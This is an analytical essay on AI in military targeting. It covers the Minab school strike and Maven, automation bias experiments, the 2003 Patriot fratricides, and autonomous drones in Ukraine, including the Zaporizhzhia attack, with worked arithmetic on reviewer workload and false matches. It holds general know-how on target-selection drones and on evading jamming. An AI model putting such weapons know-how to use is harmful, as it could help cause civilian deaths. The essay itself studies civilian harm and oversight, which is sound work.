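Minab's prosecutor said in April that 156 people had died. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists them as 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Bloomberg's count of children is slightly higher, at least 123. Many news reports call the school a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead.

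Iranian claims in the first weeks varied more. Stewart and Ali report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said 150 students had died, which Reuters could not confirm. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* gave official Iranian claims of 168 to 180 dead and an Iranian-American journalist's objection that only regime sources supported them. The US government had not confirmed any figure at that point.

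The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran for the Minab school strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* recounts that weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility by October. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* reports that the mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes that day.

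In March, the Pentagon opened a formal investigation into the Iran school strike, led by a general from outside Central Command (Centcom), which had carried out the strike. Officials say the investigation has been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The report was still unreleased on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the Pentagon to hand it over.

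The public therefore still depends on the anonymous officials' account of the findings. By their account, the error came most directly from old data, because the classification was already wrong before Maven processed it.

They also describe failures of human review. The administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left little time to finalise targets. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Centcom's own team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school site, partly because planners had decided not to involve them. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. A review might have prompted someone to ask what the building was now, but it is unclear whether it would have been enough.

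The officials say some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven, expecting it to catch old records. This is a criticism of how people used the software, and a narrower claim than some headlines make. Reporting so far has not shown that Maven misread an image of the school or produced the false military label, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that staff often form their own ideas of what such tools do. A planner who wrongly believes that the software checks for old records has less reason to check for them personally.

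After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions have already caught some anomalies. Software can apparently do some of the checking that those staff expected, but this doesn't show that it would have caught the Minab record. Planners without Maven would have started from the same wrong record. They might have noticed the problem if they had spent hours on the list instead of minutes, but the evidence made public so far is not enough to tell.

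### What commanders do with the time saved

The military case for these systems starts with the volume of data. No staff can read 150 streams, and an unread one may contain a fact that would rule out a strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said in March that AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy can react. Software also frees staff from routine work, giving them time they could spend on doubtful cases.

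Some users also think that software is less affected by emotion. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. People under pressure make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

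Targeting software could also help protect civilians. It could search for signs of a school near every target, or withhold any record that nobody has updated in five years. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely request such features and so don't get them.

Critics reply that the systems' speed and volume leave too little room for deliberation. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that armies use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, which leaves operators very little time to review each one. He adds that a design flaw can do outsized damage because the software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came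 from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and he worries that AI that merely copies current military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

Commanders can use the time that software saves to examine each target more closely or to attack more targets. The reports suggest that in both wars they mostly attacked more targets. Lavender's users describe constant pressure for more names and reviews that shrank to seconds. The Pentagon had already cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians when it compressed its planning for the attack on Iran. The software did not require this. A commander could have used Maven to prepare 200 files on the first day and had people check each one thoroughly, but that would have given Iran more time to respond, and planners wanted to paralyse its forces before it could.

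The larger number of strikes did not settle the war either. By July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

The claim that AI leads to better decisions remains hard to test. The total of 13,000 targets measures output, and it would be the same even if 50 of them had been schools. A fair test would compare strikes made with and without the software in similar conditions, counting how often they hit the wrong place and how many civilians they killed. Lewis thinks it matters most that someone checks the results afterwards, because otherwise a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

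## Why human approval can fail as control

Human approval controls a strike only if the reviewer would probably have refused had the recommendation been wrong. A reviewer who approves good and bad recommendations alike delays strikes briefly but doesn't prevent the wrong ones. Armies that use recommendation software often answer their critics by saying that a person still approves every strike, but this doesn't show that the person would refuse a bad recommendation.

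### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the ammunition truck is on the software's list and an officer is reviewing its file. To catch a mistake, the officer needs enough time to read past the summary. The officer also needs independent information, such as a fresh image or a call to a unit that can see the road. If the label, the score and the dot on the map all come from one wrong database entry, they will agree even though they are wrong.

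The officer must also *understand the system's errors*. Someone who doesn't know that the software confuses farm lorries with army trucks in snow has no reason to check more carefully when there is snow. The officer also needs *real power to refuse*. If refusing requires proof that the truck is civilian, or if a superior routinely overrules refusals, the officer can only delay the strike.

Each of these can be missing while a person formally approves every strike. Lavender's users had too little time if B.'s figure of 20 seconds per target is right, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. The planners of the Minab strike relied on an old label, and some reportedly misunderstood what Maven would catch. A commander can also remove the power to refuse without forbidding refusal. Kahn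 and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the people who wrote the procedures.

### The arithmetic of review time

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets a day, and 20 reviewers each work eight hours. Together they have 9,600 minutes, or 9.6 minutes per target, if there are no breaks or delays. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, the army needs 63 reviewers.

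If 10% of the proposals are wrong and the reviewers catch half of those, they approve 50 wrong targets a day. If they also approve all 900 sound ones, about one in 19 of the strikes approved under a reviewer's name is a mistake.

The workload also varies from day to day. The American campaign against Iran averaged about 340 targets a day, which would give the same 20 reviewers 28 minutes per file, but it hit more than 1,000 in its first 24 hours. An army with only enough reviewers for an average day will have far too few on the first day.

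Giving reviewers more time won't necessarily raise the share of mistakes they catch. Extra time helps when they use it to look for evidence outside the file, and they are less likely to do that if they already believe the machine is right.

### Experiments on deference

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no alert. The experiments below measured only whether people followed advice.

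The largest of these studies, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

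How often people switched after AI advice depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. The estimated rate was 20% for those with the least background, rose to 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who have learned enough to trust a technology without yet seeing its limits.

However, switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

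The later study by Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring error. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had been to university. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. These estimates adjust for age, sex, AI background and practice scores.

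This result is encouraging for armies, but it does not show that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers from one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also started out much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%. The statistical adjustment may not account for all of these differences.

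*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference with a different design. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, some marked as enemies and others as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

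When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from an initial average of 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second experiment, with 423 participants, disagreement led to reversals in 67.3% of cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Participants changed their answers even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible. Giving it a human shape made little difference, since people still reversed 65.1% of the time when a plain machine displayed its verdict in a text box.

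The robot also affected people who kept their answers. When it agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though it agreed at random and so gave them no evidence that they were right. A reviewer whose judgment matches the software's output may likewise feel that two sources have confirmed the target.

### How far these results carry over to war

Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend their task to model real military procedures. No lives were at stake, the participants were not soldiers, and the mark that gave the right answer had disappeared by the time they had to judge the image. The advice was also random, and an army would be unlikely to keep software that was right only half the time. Deferring to software that is usually right is often sensible. The experiment therefore does not show that officers would defer to a targeting system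 in two-thirds of disagreements.

Other differences suggest that deference could be worse in war. Participants in all three studies committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while an officer who opens a target file sees the machine's label first. The participants also had no commander waiting for the next target, and they hadn't spent weeks with a system that was nearly always right. That experience matters because, according to an earlier research review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

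People may also defer to machines less on moral questions than on others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in military dilemmas, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong. But targeting software rarely gives moral advice. It labels a truck as military, for example, and the officer decides whether attacking it is right. The officer may consider that question carefully but still rely on a wrong label.

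These experiments show that people defer easily even when researchers have asked them to be careful, but they can't show how often this happens in a headquarters. The best-documented evidence on trained operators who believed their lives were at stake comes from air defence and is about 20 years old.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, its main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in that war, killing three people.

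The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, late on 22 March 2003 by the British record. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how Patriot's computer misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile. The computer classified objects partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered many missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was thought to have, and were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land.

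The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the object's IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a device that answers a radio signal automatically, and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to the aircraft's crew, probably a power failure. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and it lacked a wider picture of nearby air traffic.

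The crew had about one minute to decide. (The three minutes reported by The Cove, an Australian Army website, cover the time from the aircraft's classification to its destruction.) They fired at the Tornado and killed both men on board. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Register (2004) dates its loss to 2 April. This time Patriot classified the jet as a ballistic missile. A Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre took it for an incoming Iraqi missile. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the pilot as Nathan White and the Tornado's crew as Kevin Main and David Williams.

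False missile tracks were a wider problem. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), a television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battery said its operators saw missile tracks for objects that did not exist and for American aircraft.

Both Tornado inquiries found that the crew had followed the rules. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the rules among the contributing factors, along with the broad criteria, IFF failures, poor communications and training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training did not focus on recognising false alarms.

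The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado therefore had very little of what a reviewer needs. They had a minute to decide and almost no information from outside their own system. They were free to hold fire, but if the symbol was right, doing so could have got them killed. They also had not learned how the software tended to fail. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army, found that operational tests had revealed the misclassification problem but that the information never reached operator training.

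The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, thought Patriot's largely automatic design was a poor match for the Iraq war, though it would make sense under a heavy missile attack. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles that threatened defended areas. A computer that mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would therefore report about as many false missiles as real ones. The board recommended giving operators more control.

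Researchers disagree about which cause mattered most. Hawley warns against blaming the operators and emphasises that their organisation trusted its technology too much, drilled crews in routines and put inexperienced people in key posts. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented the malfunction, because the malfunction resulted from a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. If Ding is right, retraining the crews would have left much of the danger in place.

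### Rejecting sound advice

Distrusting the machine would also have been risky for Patriot crews. They engaged all nine of those Iraqi missiles, and the Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. A crew that doubted every missile symbol might have let one of them through.

*Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Ding instead sees choices about software development as central to the accident. On either reading, the people who died would have been safer if the crew had acted on the system's correct information.

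Algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust advice from software, can also kill civilians. Staff may ignore a warning from targeting software that a record is out of date, as American commanders reportedly did during the war with Iran.

It is hard to say how often people reject correct AI advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians did so in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates the problem by a lot, because it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the participant's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

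### Do the remedies work?

The most popular remedy is training, and the cadets' results support it at least weakly. But the British inquiry described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, and their training had taught them to trust the system, so the content of training matters more than the amount. A short introduction to AI might do harm if Horowitz and Kahn's curve reflects how one person changes as they learn more. Their survey can't establish this, because it compared different people at a single time. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot simulations to include confusing situations and surprises. That seems sensible, since operators who practise only with a machine that is right get no chance to learn what its mistakes look like.

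A second idea is to display the system's uncertainty. Cadets responded to such information, switching nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. But the researchers randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right. The label changed how much the cadets trusted the advice without helping them to tell good advice from bad. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, a general warning that the system could be wrong did not stop most people from deferring to it.

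A separate score for each target could be more useful than a general label, but only if the score is low when the software is likely to be wrong. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were flawed, and the Tornado met all of them, so a confidence score based on those criteria might have been high.

Forced delay would probably have saved the Tornado, whose changing flight path was about to give the computer new information. If the object had been a real missile, the same delay could have killed the crew. Delay is much less risky when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, but it helps only if it provides new information. Participants in the robot experiments could take as long as they liked over their final answer, but the marked images were gone and they had nothing left to check. Holbrook and colleagues cite a more hopeful result from other researchers, who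 studied people using AI to plan healthy meals. They reduced overtrust with measures that made people think more analytically, such as a period of deliberation before the AI's answer appeared.

The remaining remedy is a second reviewer who doesn't see the machine's answer. A second person is not enough in itself, as the F/A-18 case shows, where three groups of operators made the same mistake. Suppose that each reviewer in the worked example catches half of the 100 wrong targets, wrongly rejects 10% of the 900 sound ones, and takes 30 minutes per file:

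| | Wrong targets approved per day | Sound targets rejected per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50 | 90 | 63 |
| Two reviewers with independent errors, either of whom can refuse | 25 | 171 | 125 |
| Two reviewers who always make the same errors | 50 | 90 | 125 |

Adding a second reviewer doubles the staff needed but catches no more errors if both reviewers make the same ones. Hiding the machine's label from the second reviewer should make their errors more independent, though both may still be looking at the same blurred image. Past use of the software could also lead both reviewers to make the same errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The best second reviewer may be someone who has rarely used the system, and such people will become harder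 to find as more staff use it.

None of these experiments tested a blind second reviewer on real target files. But participants gave their own answer first and still abandoned it when the machine disagreed, which suggests that an army would have to record the blind reviewer's answer and not let that person change it after seeing the software's. It could then hold every strike on which the reviewer and the software disagree until someone finds out why. In the worked example, it would hold 140 files a day, 50 of them wrong and 90 sound. If each took an hour to resolve, the army would need 18 more people.

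## Weapons that select a target after launch

A second reviewer can help only if there is a particular target to review before the strike. When software picks the target after launch, the operator has approved a place and a kind of object, and nobody reviews the software's choice. It is often hard to tell from the outside whether a drone selects its own targets, because the same aircraft can also carry software that only finishes an attack on a target its pilot has chosen.

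### Picking a target or picking a category

With *terminal guidance*, the operator still picks the target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* describes a test of the Lupynis, a small drone made by the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law and used by dozens of military units. The pilot flew it by hand, selected an old car moving along a dirt road and waited for a signal that the software had locked on. He then let go of the controls, and the drone flew itself to the car. In combat, the software takes over for about the last 500 metres.

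With *selection by category*, the operator picks only an area and a type of object. Ukraine's Hornet drones reportedly work this way. Nick Brown of Janes, a defence-intelligence company, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). The article also reports that recent attacks hit supply vehicles on the roads towards Crimea.

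If its software fails, a drone under terminal guidance may lose its lock and crash, or drift onto the vehicle next to the one the pilot marked. A drone that selects targets by category may attack something that no person ever considered, so a classifier that tends to confuse farm lorries with army trucks does much more damage in this kind of drone.

Terminal guidance and target selection use much of the same technology. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that image recognition lets a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards one by itself. The Lupynis's software already recognises vehicles and tanks, although the company says humans select the target. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* notes that two drones can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final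 decision. An army could presumably switch from terminal guidance to selection by category with a software update that nobody on the ground would notice.

### Why jamming favours software

A piloted drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. A jammer drowns out those signals with noise, so the pilot cannot see or steer. According to Hindustan Times, both armies in Ukraine jam the front so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets.

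Terminal guidance counters jamming near the target because the drone no longer needs its pilot once the software has locked on. The Fourth Law, a company that makes such guidance, says its product raises hit rates by a factor of two to five, which would explain the demand if true.

The pilot still needs a working link for long enough to find and mark the target. If the defenders jam a longer stretch of the route, the link fails before the pilot has seen the target. The drone may still find its way. Ukraine's defence ministry, in Інше ТВ's *Розумна зброя* (2026), describes software that compares the ground below with stored maps when satellite signals are unavailable. But a drone that arrives with no link has to act on instructions it was given before launch. It can fly to fixed coordinates, which works against a bridge but not against a truck that has since moved. To hit a truck, the software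 has to find one itself.

Selection by category also appeals to armies because a drone without a radio link doesn't reveal where its operator is, and a few people can launch hundreds of drones without needing a pilot for each.

Armies can keep a person in control of a drone despite jamming. Russia was the first to make large-scale use of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, and it has also used networks in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. However, a cable limits how far and how freely a drone can fly, and relays use radio, which can itself be jammed. Jamming therefore makes human control harder to maintain, especially at long range, but an army can still choose to maintain it.

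### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian Molniya drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Hindustan Times, which draws on a New York Times investigation, operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line, and the drones had no radio link back. As one approached, its software selected a target, most likely the propane tanks that its developers had trained it to recognise.

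The drone did not reach the tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, it failed to get round a building near the station, hit the wall of an apartment block and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

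Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators concluded that no pilot had flown the drone. Part of their evidence was that such drones transmitted nothing and had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that missing antennas would not prove that the software selected a target, because a drone can also follow a programmed route to a fixed point.

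The stronger evidence came from a civilian minicomputer that the Russians had not encrypted. Investigators found terrain images that the drone could use to stay on course. They said the computer's code showed which kinds of objects the software would recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The investigators all came from one side of the war, and they have described the code without publishing it. Officials showed reporters two similar drones that had failed to explode, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the New York Times article. Meduza says the computer that investigators read was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider says the minicomputers came from the wreckage of other Russian drones. If The Insider is right, the evidence that the Zaporizhzhia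 drone chose its own target depends on its resemblance to the others. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from photographs that it had made the hardware, but this does not establish what the software did.

The resemblance is still decent evidence. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack, and *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) reported three days before it that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told the New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's account, she made that conditional on the findings being confirmed.

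### How autonomous was it?

Headlines used the strongest description, as in Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). An AI-generated entry in a public database, OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), goes further and describes the drone as independently selecting and striking a petrol station. Both claims are wrong, since the operators had sent the drone to that station and it hit a different building.

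On a more modest reading, humans chose the target and the software selected only the aim point. People decided to attack Zaporizhzhia and chose the station, the kind of object to look for and the moment of launch. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the system to reporters as a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. Few people would say that a missile aimed at a warship chose its own target because it steered for the engine room instead of the bow.

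Which reading is right depends on how far from the station the software was allowed to search for a target, which the published accounts leave out. If it could attack only a tank on the station's forecourt, the operators had made nearly all of the targeting decision. But if it would have turned towards any propane tank it saw on the way in, such as one behind a restaurant, it was selecting targets in the full sense. Hindustan Times suggests that the software could search more widely, reporting that operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target, but it also reports that they launched it towards the station.

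This may matter less to the legal label than to the headlines. Under the US directive, a lawyer could argue that the weapon was semi-autonomous because the tanks at one named station form a "specific target group". That argument would be harder to make under the Geneva text, which classifies weapons by capability, since a drone that can choose among tanks can do so wherever its operators send it. The drone also seems to fit the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, because the people who launched it did not know which object it would strike.

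The software's choice of target probably did not cause the three deaths. The drone failed to avoid a building, and piloted drones crash into buildings too. A pilot might have noticed the people sheltering by the wall and turned away, but no human controlled the final approach. But Rzeczpospolita reports that, according to local services, the Russians were aiming at petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as at military sites. None of these accounts mentions a military use of this petrol station that could have made it a lawful target. If the classifier and the steering had both worked perfectly, the drone would have carried out a decision people made before launch, to blow up a propane tank at a petrol station in a city.

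### Earlier claims from Libya and Bakhmut

Similar uncertainty surrounds older cases. The best known comes from a 2021 report by the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo on the country. The panel described how forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. It said that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, hunted down the troops and their convoys. It also said these systems could attack without a data connection to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

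Many news reports described this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but the panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or document any particular attack in which the software had picked the target. The Kargu-2 can also fly under a person's control, so its presence in Libya doesn't show which mode its operators used. The chief executive of its manufacturer, STM, later denied that the drone could select and attack a target without an operator's command. The panel's account is reasonable evidence that a weapon advertised as autonomous reached a battlefield in 2020, but it supports little beyond that.

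Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had hardware to take apart, but the evidence for a later case near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, comes from one man. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* repeats what the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a Ukrainian attack roughly two years earlier. He said that ten AI-controlled quadcopters flew at Russian positions with no connection to anyone, and that operators later sent other drones to look and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

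### How common such weapons are

The most quoted figure on Ukraine's AI-guided strikes is a tenfold rise during 2026. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* attributes the figure to the defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme. Neither that article nor РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* gives the number of strikes before the rise.

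A claimed tenfold rise in AI-guided hits is hard to interpret without a starting figure. Ukraine's drone units, using drones of all kinds, hit more than a million verified targets in the first half of the year and a few weeks beyond, or around 150,000 a month, according to the ministry's total in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Безпілотники перетнули позначку в мільйон уражених цілей від початку року* (2026). A tenfold rise might have taken the AI-guided share of those hits from 1% to 10%, or from 0.1% to 1%.

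The figure also seems to refer mostly to terminal guidance. The ministry and Brave1 announced it alongside a trial in which each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it after the pilot had let go of the controls. Passing required two hits in three attempts, and six of the seven companies passed. The trial shows that the technology works well enough to buy, at least under test conditions, but not that the software is choosing Russian targets.

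Accounts conflict on what Ukraine allows its drones to do. The defence ministry told Інше ТВ that more than 70 types of AI system are in use, that it wants every drone at the front to have machine vision and AI, and that a person makes the final choice of target. UNITED24 Media says that the ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous operation, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. According to Meduza, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza adds that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. Brown's description of the Hornet is also hard to reconcile with the rules. The tests may be an exception, or officials may count the decision to launch as the human choice of target.

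The Russian V2U strike drone shows why analysts struggle to count weapons that select a target after launch. Rzeczpospolita lists it with the Molniya among the aircraft on which Russia is testing autonomous systems around Zaporizhzhia. UNITED24 Media, in an article about another drone, quotes a Ukrainian source who says that the V2U uses machine vision for terminal targeting, like a self-guiding warhead. Both descriptions could be accurate for different flights. Finding a computer in the wreckage doesn't show whether the drone selected its own target, because terminal guidance needs a computer too. Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, says in OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ* that some of Russia's AI-equipped drones act fully autonomously while others mix remote and automatic control, but he gives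 no numbers for either group.

Nobody outside the two armies can produce a reliable total. Explosions destroy much of the evidence, and the governments that hold the rest have a stake in what the totals show. It is safe to say that terminal guidance is now routine on both sides and that both are at least experimenting with selecting targets by category.

### The argument from necessity

Ukrainians who defend these weapons mostly argue that they have little choice. Azhnyuk told NPR that Russia is using the same technology, and that if Russia lets AI make decisions while Ukraine refuses to, Ukraine will lose, because machines decide in microseconds and human control takes minutes, hours or days. If Ukraine loses, he said, "there's no way for us to argue about the ethics of AI."

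This is a serious argument from a country under invasion, and for terminal guidance it seems close to decisive. A person still picks the target, and without the software many of the drones would crash when jamming started. A drone that hits the tank its pilot chose is also safer for bystanders than one that falls at random.

Speed is a weaker argument for letting weapons select targets by category. It matters most in defence, for example against incoming attack drones, and even there the interceptors that РБК-Украина describes chase a drone only after an operator has locked on to it. A strike on a supply truck 100 miles behind the front doesn't need a decision in microseconds, but the operator can't see the truck. A better link would solve this where one is possible. Elsewhere, the army has to give up some targets or accept more mistakes. Ukraine's own citizens would bear some of the risk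 from those mistakes, because they drive on the occupied roads that the Hornets search.

Any side can argue from necessity. Russian commanders also face jamming and could defend the Molniya with the same argument. The duty to spare civilians still applies even if the enemy has ignored it.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, supports the Ukrainian position for different reasons. He told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is largely an illusion, since operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine, and that a state facing an existential threat will use whatever means it has. He is right that approval can be empty, but an army that keeps human reviewers can give them more time or better information.

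An army that accepts the whole argument from necessity would still have to decide how widely a drone should search.

### Why area and time matter

Suppose that an army sends a munition to look for military trucks in a district with 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre that resemble one, and that the software wrongly matches 5% of those. Then

expected false matches = lookalikes per square kilometre × area × false-match rate

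A search of 4 square kilometres covers two lookalikes and yields 0.1 expected false matches. A search of 100 square kilometres covers 50 and yields 2.5. Suppose also that there are 0.04 real military trucks per square kilometre, or one in every 25, and that the software finds 90% of them:

| | 4 km² | 100 km² |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike civilian vehicles | 2 | 50 |
| Expected false matches | 0.1 | 2.5 |
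| Chance of at least one false match | 10% | 92% |
| Expected real matches | 0.14 | 3.6 |
| Share of matches that are right | 59% | 59% |

The chances in the third row are calculated as if the software's errors were independent. If the errors all involve one common model of lorry, they will cluster, with several in one district and none in the next.

The last row shows that shrinking the area cuts the number of false matches but doesn't make any single match more trustworthy, because the number of real trucks in it falls at the same rate. Matches become more trustworthy only if the commander has a reason for choosing those particular 4 square kilometres. If a reconnaissance flight has just seen five army trucks there, the search should produce 4.5 real matches and 0.1 false ones, so 98% of the matches will be right. A tight limit works best when it forces someone to find out where the enemy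 is before launching.

A munition that explodes on impact can strike only once, so an average of 2.5 false matches means that it will very probably come across a civilian vehicle that looks like a target, and may do so before it meets a real one. False matches also add up across launches. A hundred munitions that each search a separate area of 4 square kilometres will make about ten false matches between them.

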